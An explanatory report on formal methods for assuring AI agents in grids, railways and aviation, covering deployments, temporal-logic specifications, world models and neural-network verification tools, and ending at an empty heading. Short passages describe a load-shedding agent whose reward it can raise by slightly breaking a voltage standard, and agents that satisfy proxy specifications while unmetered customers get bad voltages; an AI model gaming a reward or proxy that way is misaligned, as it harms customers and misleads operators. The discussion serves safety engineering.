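# Formal assurance methods for AI agents in safety-critical transport and energy infrastructure

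## What do AI agents do in transport and energy systems?

An AI agent is a computer system that observes a process and repeatedly chooses actions on it. In transport and energy, the process is physical, such as a car closing on the vehicle ahead, a junction with several late trains, or a power grid on a windy day. A wrong action can kill people or black out a region, so operators and regulators want assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Formal methods provide assurance through mathematics. Engineers describe precisely what a system can do and what it must never do, then prove that the description permits no forbidden behaviour.

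The word "agent" covers systems of very different sizes. A small neural network can keep a car's speed steady. A policy produced by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) can choose which switches to open in a power grid or which train waits at a junction. A large language model can take an engineer's request in plain English, run a grid simulator and write up the result.

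### The control loop

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, is a simple example of a control system. The plant is the physical thing being controlled, here the car and the gap ahead of it. The controller reads the gap and the speeds many times a second and sets an acceleration. Each setting changes the gap, which affects the next setting, so the controller and plant form a closed loop.

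Safety depends on the whole control loop, including the physical system and its surroundings. A car moving at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If it follows a lorry at 70 metres and the lorry hits an obstacle and stops instantly, no later choice by the controller can prevent the crash. Safety engineers call this situation a hazard, meaning a state that leads to an accident once the surroundings turn unfavourable. To stay out of that state, the controller has to act well before anything looks wrong.

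Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, the precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. Validation establishes that the specification suits the real use. For example, proving that a car never comes within two metres of the vehicle it follows is verification. If the specification assumes that this vehicle is always the same one, a motorcyclist who cuts in reveals a fault in validation, because the proof is still correct but does not cover this case. Engineers also look for a fail-safe state, which the system can enter and hold without danger. A stopped train is usually in one, but an aircraft in flight and a live power grid have no equally simple fail-safe state.

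A neural network can replace the controller in the loop. The network is a chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, with weights set by training. One advantage is speed, because a small network can imitate an optimisation program that would run too slowly on the car's own computer. Nobody can approve ten accelerations a second, so the network acts without approval of each action, and human supervision consists of a driver ready to brake. Production cruise control, however, has mostly relied on control laws that engineers design by hand, and the neural version serves mainly as a standard test problem in verification research. Driverless taxis do carry passengers using learned software, but their networks are far larger and must also recognise what is on the road.

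### Keeping a grid within limits and traffic apart

A power grid must stay within several limits. Generation must match consumption from second to second. When it falls short, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops below its nominal value (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America). Automatic controls then raise output or, as a last resort, disconnect customers. Voltage at every substation must stay within a band. Each line also has a thermal limit, because current heats the conductor. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) expresses this limit as a loading ratio, ρ, which is close to one when a line is near its thermal limit. A lasting overload may disconnect the line, shifting its power to neighbouring lines, which can overload in turn. Operators guard against such cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires the rest of the grid to stay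 within limits after the loss of any single component. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, carry 60 apiece. Both have a ρ of 0.6, but the pair fails the N-1 rule because losing one line would put 120 megawatts on the other.

Operators can relieve a congested line by changing power stations' output, which is expensive, or by switching lines and substation connections to reroute power. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, point out that switching uses circuit breakers the grid already has and that its effects spread across the network, whereas changes in generation have more local effects. Choosing a configuration is difficult because there are so many. Twenty lines that can each be open or closed allow 2²⁰ configurations, more than a million, and researchers turn to machine learning to search spaces this large.

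Railways keep trains apart by reserving track. An interlocking, the safety logic that controls signals and points, holds a signal at red until the route beyond it is locked and free of other trains, and protection equipment brakes a train that would run past its permitted stopping point. Dispatchers work above this layer and decide which train goes first, so a poor dispatching decision normally delays trains by minutes without endangering lives. Aircraft have no track to reserve, so controllers on the ground keep them a minimum distance apart, commonly five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising altitude, and a collision-avoidance system on board instructs the pilots if that separation is lost. Human controllers carry the final responsibility, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues,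 2025) identifies the amount of traffic they can monitor as the main constraint on airspace capacity, which gives the industry a reason to want automated help.

### Who decides in late 2026

Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three ways for a person and an AI to share control. In the first, the AI only informs and suggests, and the person carries out every action. In the second, both can decide and act, and each keeps the other informed. In the third, the AI runs whole functions by itself, while the person directs them and steps in when something fails. Nearly all network-dispatch tools with a documented role in a control room are of the first kind.

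Learning to Run a Power Network is a well-known benchmark series for grid switching, in which an agent operates a simulated grid step by step. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* notes that reinforcement learning does well on the benchmark, but that human operators must also be able to audit what a policy recommends. The benchmark is still the usual test for such agents. For example, *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (November 2026) uses the version from AI4REALNET, a European research project with grid, rail and air-traffic operators.

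Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in the control room of a transmission system operator (a company that runs a high-voltage grid). It checks for congested lines up to 24 hours ahead and offers human operators a set of different plans, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operators choose and act. GridOptions finds the plans by quality-diversity optimisation, a search for solutions that are both good and different from one another, rather than by reinforcement learning. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would consider more autonomy only after the present version has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

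Some Chinese distribution grids, the lower-voltage networks that deliver power locally, have gone further. Xinhua reports that in a pilot in Xinchang County, a dispatch agent built with reinforcement learning responded to a surge of solar power one June day by ordering hydropower units to stop and reconfiguring five lines, which ended a reverse flow of electricity. The agent acted on real equipment, but the lines ran at 10 and 35 kilovolts, so the pilot provides little evidence about high-voltage transmission, where one error can spread across a region. Jiaxing, in the same province, takes a more cautious approach. China Daily (2025) describes a "virtual chief dispatcher" named Qihang that supports a human dispatcher by detecting anomalies, preparing work orders and making telephone calls.

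Rail dispatching has the same gap between learned policies and working tools. DB InfraGO, which manages Germany's main rail network, uses an assistant called ADA-PMB, described by Zieger and Richta (2025) in *DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*. The program takes a snapshot of the traffic, builds a mathematical model of the possible routes, speeds and train orders, and searches for at most 60 seconds for the plan with the least total delay. It passes on a plan only if that plan is provably within 10% of the best possible one. Machine learning plays a minor part by predicting speed profiles as hints for the optimiser. The optimiser is free to depart from them, so a bad hint can slow the search but can't make an invalid plan acceptable. The company considered a purely learned dispatcher but rejected it, more for fairness than for safety. Zieger and Richta write that such a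 system is "mainly a black box", and that an infrastructure manager must be able to show that it treats competing train companies equally.

When a dispatcher accepts a recommendation from ADA-PMB, DB InfraGO's AI-based scheduling assistant, they phone the signal setter, who is responsible for operational safety in the area and makes the change. According to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*, the tool now covers four busy corridor regions, and people still make the final decision and carry out the safety check.

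Reinforcement learning for German trains is still in simulation. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System* describes prototypes that manage a small section of the network, with first operational use planned on Stuttgart's suburban railway from 2029. Research policies work at a much smaller scale than the full German network, which carries over 40,000 train journeys a day. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026), researchers using the Flatland rail simulator stopped training their route-finding policy once its success rate passed 50% with 15 trains on a map of 30 by 30 cells, because further training brought little improvement.

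Language-model agents were first used in these sectors for office work. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work as a loop of observing, reasoning, acting and updating a memory, so an early mistake can grow with each round. In grid engineering, an action is usually a call to a tool, such as a program that computes the flow on every line. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that looks for remedies when a failure pushes a simulated grid outside its limits. The agent repaired 17 of 39 cases. They judge that agents' skills have "barely reached" engineering work that demands verified computation.

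AI agents are most commonly used for planning. China Southern Power Grid (2026) demonstrated an agent that drafts a distribution network plan, with a risk assessment, in ten minutes. In the United States, the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI tools for parts of the process of connecting new power plants (Canary Media, *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*). Errors in such work can be serious, but engineers have weeks to find them. Real-time support for American grid operators is at an earlier stage. The Department of Energy is funding it through the Genesis Mission (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). One of the funded teams has yet to build its system, which would suggest solutions to operators (KJZZ, 2026).

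Agents already have more freedom on the customer's side of the meter. Xinhua (2026) describes a Chinese product as an autonomous decision-maker that turns a factory manager's typed instruction ("charge the batteries when power is cheap in the morning") into a complete energy schedule within seconds. A bad schedule would mostly cost one factory money.

### Formal methods before AI

Engineers have long used formal proof in transport. They used the B method, devised by Jean-Raymond Abrial, to develop the safety-critical software for the driverless trains that began running on line 14 of the Paris Metro in 1998. The developers first wrote an abstract specification with the properties that must always hold, such as that two trains never occupy the same protected section. They then added detail in steps until the specification could be translated automatically into program code. Each step produced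 proof obligations, small theorems stating that the more detailed version still respects the one before it. In 1999, Patrick Behm and colleagues reported about 27,800 such obligations for some 86,000 lines of code, and said that later testing had found no errors in the proved software. The proof covered only the software, so engineers had to establish separately that the brakes would deliver the assumed deceleration on a wet rail.

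ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace an older generation, posed a harder problem because a computer had generated its logic. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move and assigned penalties to collisions and needless alerts. An optimisation program then calculated the advice with the lowest expected penalty for every combination of altitudes, climb rates and time to closest approach, and stored the results in a large table. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used formal proof to check that table. For each advisory, such as an instruction to climb, they derived the set of situations in which obeying it keeps the aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They assumed that the pilot responds within a fixed delay and with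 at least a stated acceleration, and that the other aircraft holds its course. When they compared the table with these sets, they found situations in which its advice was not safe under those assumptions.

### What learned components change

A reviewer of line 14 could trace a requirement to the code that implements it. The ACAS X table was too large to read, but each entry had a plain meaning and came from a model that people had written. A trained network has neither traceable code nor entries with a plain meaning. Its behaviour comes from examples or from rewards in a simulator, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "brake when the gap is short". If the training data contain no iced-over sensor, nobody has chosen how the network responds to one. Retraining can change its response to any input, including in situations that engineers had already checked. Proofs about a network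 are still possible because it is a mathematical function, but they have to start from the trained network because there is no design to work from.

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created a security problem they still struggle with. They say that few guardrails exist and that people will have fewer chances to intervene or reverse course as AI replaces staff. They also describe AI as "becoming essential" to managing the grid, which goes further than the control-room evidence above, where most tools only advise operators.

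Advice can still do harm. Rojas and colleagues note that a misreported voltage limit can pass straight into a dispatch decision, and a person who approves recommendations under time pressure may check few of them. It may also be impossible to find out afterwards what happened. An expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Planned changes will also leave less room for human checking. Trackopedia reports that DB InfraGO plans, by the end of 2027, to build ADA-PMB into dispatchers' workstations and eliminate the telephone call to the signal setter. The dispatcher and signal setter will still be able to reject a recommendation, but they will speak to each other only when they disagree.

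## What must a mathematical guarantee contain?

As people check fewer of an agent's actions, they must rely more on what engineers establish beforehand. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists three things that a mathematical guarantee needs: a world model, a specification of acceptable behaviour and a verifier. The world model describes the plant and its surroundings, including how the agent's actions change them. The verifier checks whether the agent meets the specification within that model.

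Without a world model, engineers can prove only facts about the agent's inputs and outputs. They might show that a network always commands full braking when the measured gap falls below 20 metres, but not that the car then stops in time.

With all three parts in place, the guarantee takes this form:

> For every starting state x₀ in X₀ and every disturbance w in W, the closed loop satisfies φ.

X₀ is the set of conditions in which the agent may start work, and φ is the specification. A disturbance w is a complete history of everything the agent does not choose, such as demand, faults and meter errors. W is the set of disturbances that the world model allows. It usually contains infinitely many histories, so no test programme can run them all.

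Sometimes W contains a disturbance that would defeat any controller. Engineers can then bound the chance of failure instead:

> For every starting state x₀ in X₀, the probability that the closed loop violates φ is at most δ.

The world model now has to include how likely each disturbance is. Engineers who are unsure of the probabilities can put a set of probability distributions into the model and require the bound to hold for each one. The formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows for this, because its world model maps each state and action to a set of distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns every pair of agent and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number.

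Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. Abate (2025) uses this difference in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, training neural networks to serve as certificates, which are mathematical objects whose existence, once checked, proves a property. A solver then checks the certificates using the full model. Users have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, but not the training.

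### A voltage limit in temporal logic

An operator might require that every voltage on a feeder, a line that distributes power to a neighbourhood, stays between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value and returns to that band within two seconds after a fault. In signal temporal logic, such requirements are written as formulas about measured quantities over time. The formulas combine comparisons, such as "voltage is at least 0.95", with time operators. □[a,b] means "at every moment from a to b", and ◇[a,b] means "at some moment from a to b". *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) uses the same operators for requirements on grid frequency after a component fails.

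Let B mean that every voltage on the feeder is in the band. The obvious formula, □B, is impossible to satisfy, because a short circuit pulls the voltage down whatever the agent does. The formula has to excuse the fault and allow time for recovery. If a fault begins at time t₁ and protection equipment clears it at t₂, the requirement becomes:

> φ = □[0, t₁) B and ◇[t₂, t₂ + 2] □[0, 60] B

The formula requires the voltages to stay in the band until the fault. Within two seconds of the fault being cleared, they must be in the band and stay there for a full minute. Without the inner □, a voltage that reached 0.95 for an instant and then fell again would satisfy the formula.

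A very simple feeder allows a proof by hand. Its customers have a net demand of p megawatts, which is steady during the period in question and lies anywhere between −2 (when solar panels produce more than customers use) and 4. The agent controls an inverter, a power-electronic converter that can inject or absorb up to 4 megavars of reactive power. Reactive power delivers no net energy but shifts the voltage. With u for the injected amount, the world model is:

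> V = 1.00 − 0.02p + 0.01u

The agent reads the demand with an error of at most 0.25 megawatts and sets u to twice the reading or to the inverter's limit, whichever is smaller. While the inverter is within its limits, the injection cancels the effect of demand, and the meter error moves the voltage by at most 0.005. At higher demand the inverter stays at 4 megavars, so V = 1.04 − 0.02p, which reaches its minimum of 0.96 at 4 megawatts. Every voltage before the fault therefore lies between 0.96 and 1.005.

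After the fault, the inverter restarts from zero and adds 4 megavars per second. In the hardest case, again a demand of 4 megawatts, the voltage starts at 0.92 and reaches 0.95 after 0.75 seconds, when the injection reaches 3 megavars. The voltage then stays in the band, so φ holds for every demand and meter error in W.

Signal temporal logic also measures the margin by which a system satisfies or violates a formula. This margin, called robustness, is positive if the system satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For "always", robustness is the smallest distance from the limit over the period, here 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01. Each megawatt of demand lowers the voltage by 0.02, so demand could rise to 4.5 megawatts before the proof failed.

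### What the voltage proof assumes

The conclusion of the algebra above applies to the real feeder only while the following assumptions hold, although the algebra itself is correct either way. Each row changes one assumption and keeps demand at 4 megawatts unless it lists another figure.

| Assumption | How it can become false | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Network map | Switching reroutes supply through a line twice as long, which doubles both voltage effects | Voltage is 0.92 |
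| Load range | A new vehicle-charging depot raises demand to 5 MW | Voltage is 0.94 |
| Sensor accuracy | The meter freezes at 1 MW, so the agent injects only 2 megavars | Voltage is 0.94 |
| Device response | The inverter adds 1 megavar per second instead of 4 | Recovery takes 3 seconds and misses the deadline |
| Software | A sign error makes the program absorb reactive power instead of injecting it | Voltage is 0.88 |
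| Actuators | The inverter can supply only 2 megavars | Voltage is 0.94 |

The last assumption can fail even when all the equipment is working. An inverter's active power P and reactive power Q must satisfy P² + Q² ≤ S², where S is the inverter's capacity. A 5 megavolt-ampere inverter that delivers 3 megawatts of solar power has 4 megavars of reactive capacity left, but at 4.6 megawatts it has only about 2.

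Customers' equipment can also behave in ways the model leaves out. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes faults after which voltage stayed low for several seconds because air-conditioner motors had stalled. The simple model has no motors, so a proof based on it would show voltage recovering in 0.75 seconds even on a feeder where stalled motors make that impossible.

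Assumptions can also be too strong. If they contradict one another, W is empty, and any statement about "every disturbance in W" is true but worthless. Engineers can guard against this by finding at least one realistic history that meets all the assumptions.

### Kinds of guarantee

In formal methods, a safety property rules out some event, and a finite recording can show a violation. One reading of 0.94 before the fault is enough. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as "the voltage eventually returns". No finite recording can refute this property, because the voltage may still return later. It is also of little use to customers, because it sets no limit on how long an outage can last. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property in this technical sense, because a finite recording can then show that the voltage did not return in time.

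Stability means the effect of a small disturbance stays small. In the stronger form that engineers usually want, the effect also dies away. Stability does not imply safety. For example, a feeder whose voltage settles at 0.93 after every disturbance is stable but violates the limit. A voltage can also stay within limits without ever settling, as when it swings between 0.96 and 1.04 forever.

Temporal logic can express several versions of recovery. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that the pattern "eventually always", used in φ above, accepts any lasting recovery before the deadline. Suppose the voltage returns after 0.5 seconds, drops out at 0.8 and returns for good at 1.8. This behaviour satisfies φ but fails their stricter formula, which requires the first recovery to last. They also argue that some tasks shouldn't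 require a condition to hold always. A self-driving car may have to leave its lane briefly when another vehicle crowds it, so they would instead require a quick and lasting return to the lane.

Guarantees also differ in how they treat uncertainty. A worst-case guarantee covers every disturbance in W, however unlikely, while a probabilistic guarantee weights disturbances by their likelihood. If demand on the example feeder exceeds 4.5 megawatts on one day in a thousand and every other assumption holds, no worst-case guarantee covers all days, but the chance of a violation on a given day is at most 0.1%. A statistical guarantee estimates this probability from a sample of runs, so an unlucky sample can make it wrong even if the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a car's clean record is evidence only about the conditions in which it drove. Those conditions may change if human drivers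 become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them.

Finally, a guarantee covers either a fixed period or unlimited time. For unlimited time, engineers usually prove that every step from a safe region ends in that region, so a system that starts there never leaves. Even then, errors in the model can accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. An agent that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and ε equal to one in a million, this bound is 99.6% for an hour and practically zero for a year. By then the proof provides no assurance, although the system may still meet its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest deploying an agent for a limited period, then switching to a safe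 mode unless the verifier approves the agent again.

### Where specifications come from and how they go wrong

Most specifications in these sectors start as prose in standards, operating rules and analyses of past accidents. *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) translates a proposed rule of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, into signal temporal logic. Under the rule, a data centre must stay connected during voltage dips, keep drawing a share of its power during shallower ones, and return to 90% of its previous power level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The translation combines an assumption about how deep and long the dip may be with a guarantee that the data centre must uphold whenever the assumption is true.

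The work exposed two gaps in the rule. ERCOT does not define whether the "pre-disturbance level" is an instantaneous reading or an average, and the two can differ greatly when an AI training job changes its power use within seconds. A momentary spike to 90% would also satisfy the rule as written. Wang and colleagues chose the instantaneous reading and required the power to hold for a set period. A proof that a system satisfies their formula establishes compliance with the rule only if ERCOT accepts both choices.

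A formal specification can also reveal that no controller could comply. Wang and colleagues modelled a 200-megawatt data centre whose converters were rated at 25 megavolt-amperes per computing node. When grid voltage fell to 0.63 of nominal, staying connected used so much converter capacity that the facility could draw only 92 of the required 126 megawatts. Converters rated at 38 megavolt-amperes solved the problem in the model. Because the required power falls with the voltage, a shallower dip can be harder to handle than the deepest one, so they examined 81 depths. Their guarantee depends on a simplified network model, the hardware limits, and the voltage and workload histories they supplied.

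"Always" and "eventually" are not enough to express some rules. IEEE 1547-2018, an American standard for solar panels, batteries and other local generation, limits the total time that voltage may exceed a given level over a minute, for example 1.6 milliseconds above 1.7 times the nominal peak. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for such totals.

With reinforcement learning, the reward can differ from the specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020) cites a standard under which voltage must return to at least 0.8 of nominal within 0.33 seconds of a fault's clearance, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. The agent, which can disconnect customers to help the voltage recover, receives a large penalty of −1,000 only if voltage is still below 0.95 after four seconds. Between 1.5 and 4 seconds, it receives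 a small penalty proportional to the shortfall. It is also penalised for each customer load that it disconnects. Depending on the weights, it can get a higher reward by breaking the standard slightly than by disconnecting more load, so a high reward does not prove compliance. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) treats the three voltage limits as safety bounds that the agent must obey while it maximises its reward.

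An agent that does nothing can also satisfy an incomplete specification. A train that never leaves the depot never collides, and a grid agent that never operates a switch never causes an overload by switching. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* mentions a more sophisticated measure, limits on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, but an idle agent meets these automatically too. The usual remedy is to require progress as well, for instance that the train reach its destination while avoiding every forbidden state.

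Inaction by one component can also endanger the larger system. A data centre protects its equipment by disconnecting from the grid when the voltage dips. Wang and colleagues report that a single line fault in Virginia in 2024 led data centres to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once, and a similar event in July 2026 involved roughly 3,000. Each disconnection would have satisfied a specification that covered only the building, which is why the new rules require data centres to stay connected.

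Specifications often use a proxy, something easy to measure that normally accompanies the real goal. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may stop corresponding to the goal once a system optimises for it. For example, if φ mentions only the voltages at metered points, an agent can keep those in the band while customers at the unmetered end of the feeder receive voltages below it.

### Can engineers model the physical world well enough?

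The main objection to such guarantees concerns the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, quotes a critic who expects proofs to cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. The critic's example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified its onboard software, but the proof did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. The critic adds that physical guarantees would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions and would hold only briefly.

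Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but it shows only that proof is no worse than testing in this respect. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, this would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weak for a car or a grid controller, which can kill people through a simple mistake.

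A stronger reply is that a model can be conservative instead of exact. Engineers can use an over-approximation, a model that includes every behaviour of the real system and perhaps some impossible ones. The feeder proof, for instance, used only the range of demand, so it did not need exact starting conditions. A commenter on the essay finds it laughable that anyone could build over-approximations that are both sound and useful. A model that allows too many impossible behaviours can indeed make a safety property unprovable, but how serious this problem is depends on the domain.

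Power networks suit conservative models well. The physics of wires and transformers is well understood, the operator has records of the equipment, and the essay names electrical grids as a good fit. Extra caution mostly costs money, such as for a larger inverter. Railways are similar, since assuming poor brakes and wet rails means longer gaps between trains. Grid models are weakest for equipment that customers connect, such as air conditioners and data centres, because the operator often cannot see its protective settings. Connection rules like ERCOT's help by replacing guesses about those devices with requirements the operator can enforce.

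Open roads are much harder. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 2.3 seconds to stop. A pedestrian two metres from its path, moving at two metres per second, can be in front of it after one second. To stop within that second, the car could drive at no more than about 22 kilometres per hour, even if it reacted instantly. A model that allows for every possible step by every pedestrian would make the car crawl past any busy pavement. For the car to drive at normal speeds, engineers have to assume that people will not suddenly step out, and nobody can enforce that assumption.

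Representing uncertainty explicitly helps where good data exist. Grid operators have years of records on demand and equipment failures, although these provide little evidence about rare combinations of events. Road data are also plentiful, but people adapt to automated cars, so probabilities estimated from past traffic may not hold in future.

Engineers can also monitor the assumptions during operation and switch to a backup controller when one fails. The guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, so monitoring them is useful even to someone who really has a guarantee, though the commenter calls it pointless. How useful it is depends on how much warning it gives. On a feeder, demand that climbs towards 4.5 megawatts over several minutes leaves time to act, while stalled motors after a fault leave almost none. In a car, a monitor can detect heavy rain or the edge of the mapped area early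 enough to slow down, but when it detects that a pedestrian has stepped out, the car may already be too close to stop.

Restricting the domain works best when it removes the behaviour that engineers cannot model. A fenced motorway keeps out most pedestrians, which makes it more like a railway. A driverless taxi's service area limits which streets the taxi uses, but not who crosses them.

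## How can a neural network be proved to respect limits?

Engineers can describe a trained network exactly, unlike a pedestrian's behaviour, so they can prove facts about the network before analysing what the car or the grid does with its output. They typically set a lower and an upper limit for each input, forming a box, and check whether every combination of input values in the box produces an acceptable output. For the cruise-control network that must brake at gaps below 20 metres, the box covers gaps from 0 to 20 metres and every speed the car can reach.

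A verification tool usually looks for a counterexample, an input in the box whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on that input and see the failure. If it shows that no counterexample exists, the condition holds for all infinitely many inputs in the box.

### Exact encoding

Most networks in this research use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z when z is positive (the active case) and zero otherwise (the inactive case). The choice between these two cases is the only nonlinear step.

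A mixed-integer linear program can express that choice exactly. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, give the standard encoding for a neuron whose sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. With a for the output and b for a variable that is either 0 or 1, the constraints are:

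> a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·b, a ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

If b is 1, the second and fourth constraints force a to equal z. If b is 0, the first and third force a to be zero. A solver then finds the largest amount by which the network's output can exceed its limit. If that amount is zero or negative, no input in the box breaks the condition.

A simple example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the specification y ≤ 1.5. Each of the two neurons can be active or inactive, which gives four cases. If only one neuron is active, y is either x or −x, so it is at most 1. The other two cases are possible only at x = 0, where y is 0. The maximum of y is therefore 1, and the specification holds.

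The number of combinations doubles with every ReLU, so 300 ReLUs give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method settles every such question quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

This result concerns the worst case. On a given box, many neurons can take only one of their two cases, and fixing a few others often decides the rest. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs eliminated all the others. Running times are still hard to predict, and a tool that runs out of time returns "unknown". That answer does not count as proof in a safety argument, even if the network is safe.

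### Bounds on the output

Tools can avoid most of this search by computing bounds instead of exact values. The simplest method, interval propagation, passes a range through each layer. In the example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, which puts y between 0 and 2. This over-approximation is too wide to prove y ≤ 1.5 because the method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x, which means they can't both be large at once.

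CROWN, a method that uses linear bounds, keeps track of that dependence. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. When z ranges from l to u across zero, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line is αz, for any α from 0 to 1. CROWN works backwards from the output to the inputs, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight that multiplies it. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to calculate.

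In the example, ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ −x/2 + 1/2. When CROWN adds these bounds, x cancels and y ≤ 1, which is the true maximum of y.

Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the choice of α. The function v = x − 2·ReLU(x) never exceeds zero on the same box. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line αx gives the upper bound v ≤ (1 − 2α)x. The maximum of this bound over the box is 1 when α is 0 or 1, but 0 when α is one half. The extension α-CROWN uses gradient descent to search for good values of α.

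### Branch and bound

If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem and bounds each part separately. In the example, splitting at x = 0 makes even interval bounds tight enough. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron lies between 0 and 1 and the second is zero, so y is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron is zero and the second lies between 0 and 1, so y is again at most 1. The limit y ≤ 1.5 therefore holds for the whole box.

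The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these techniques. According to Li and colleagues, it usually searches for a counterexample first, then computes bounds once for the whole box, and splits the box only if neither step gives an answer. One rule is to split along the input whose range multiplied by its coefficient in the linear bound is largest, since that input affects the bound most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces of the box at once.

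Splitting the inputs works well when there are only a few of them. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. For networks with this many inputs, tools usually split individual neurons into their active and inactive cases. For a ReLU network, this procedure always ends in a proof or a counterexample if it has unlimited time.

### ACAS Xu

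The best-known transport example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its table of advice took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system then selects the advisory with the lowest score.

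Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex, a solver they built for ReLU networks. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined range of encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Another property required a low score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on the other four.

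A third property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice for a distant, slower intruder, failed on 35 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The counterexamples showed that the specification was stricter than intended.

These networks are now an easy test for verification tools. In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for such tools, three entrants settled all 186 combinations of network and property, taking at most 116 seconds on each combination and only a few seconds on many. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 139 of the answers were proofs and 47 were counterexamples.

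### What the 2026 competition measured

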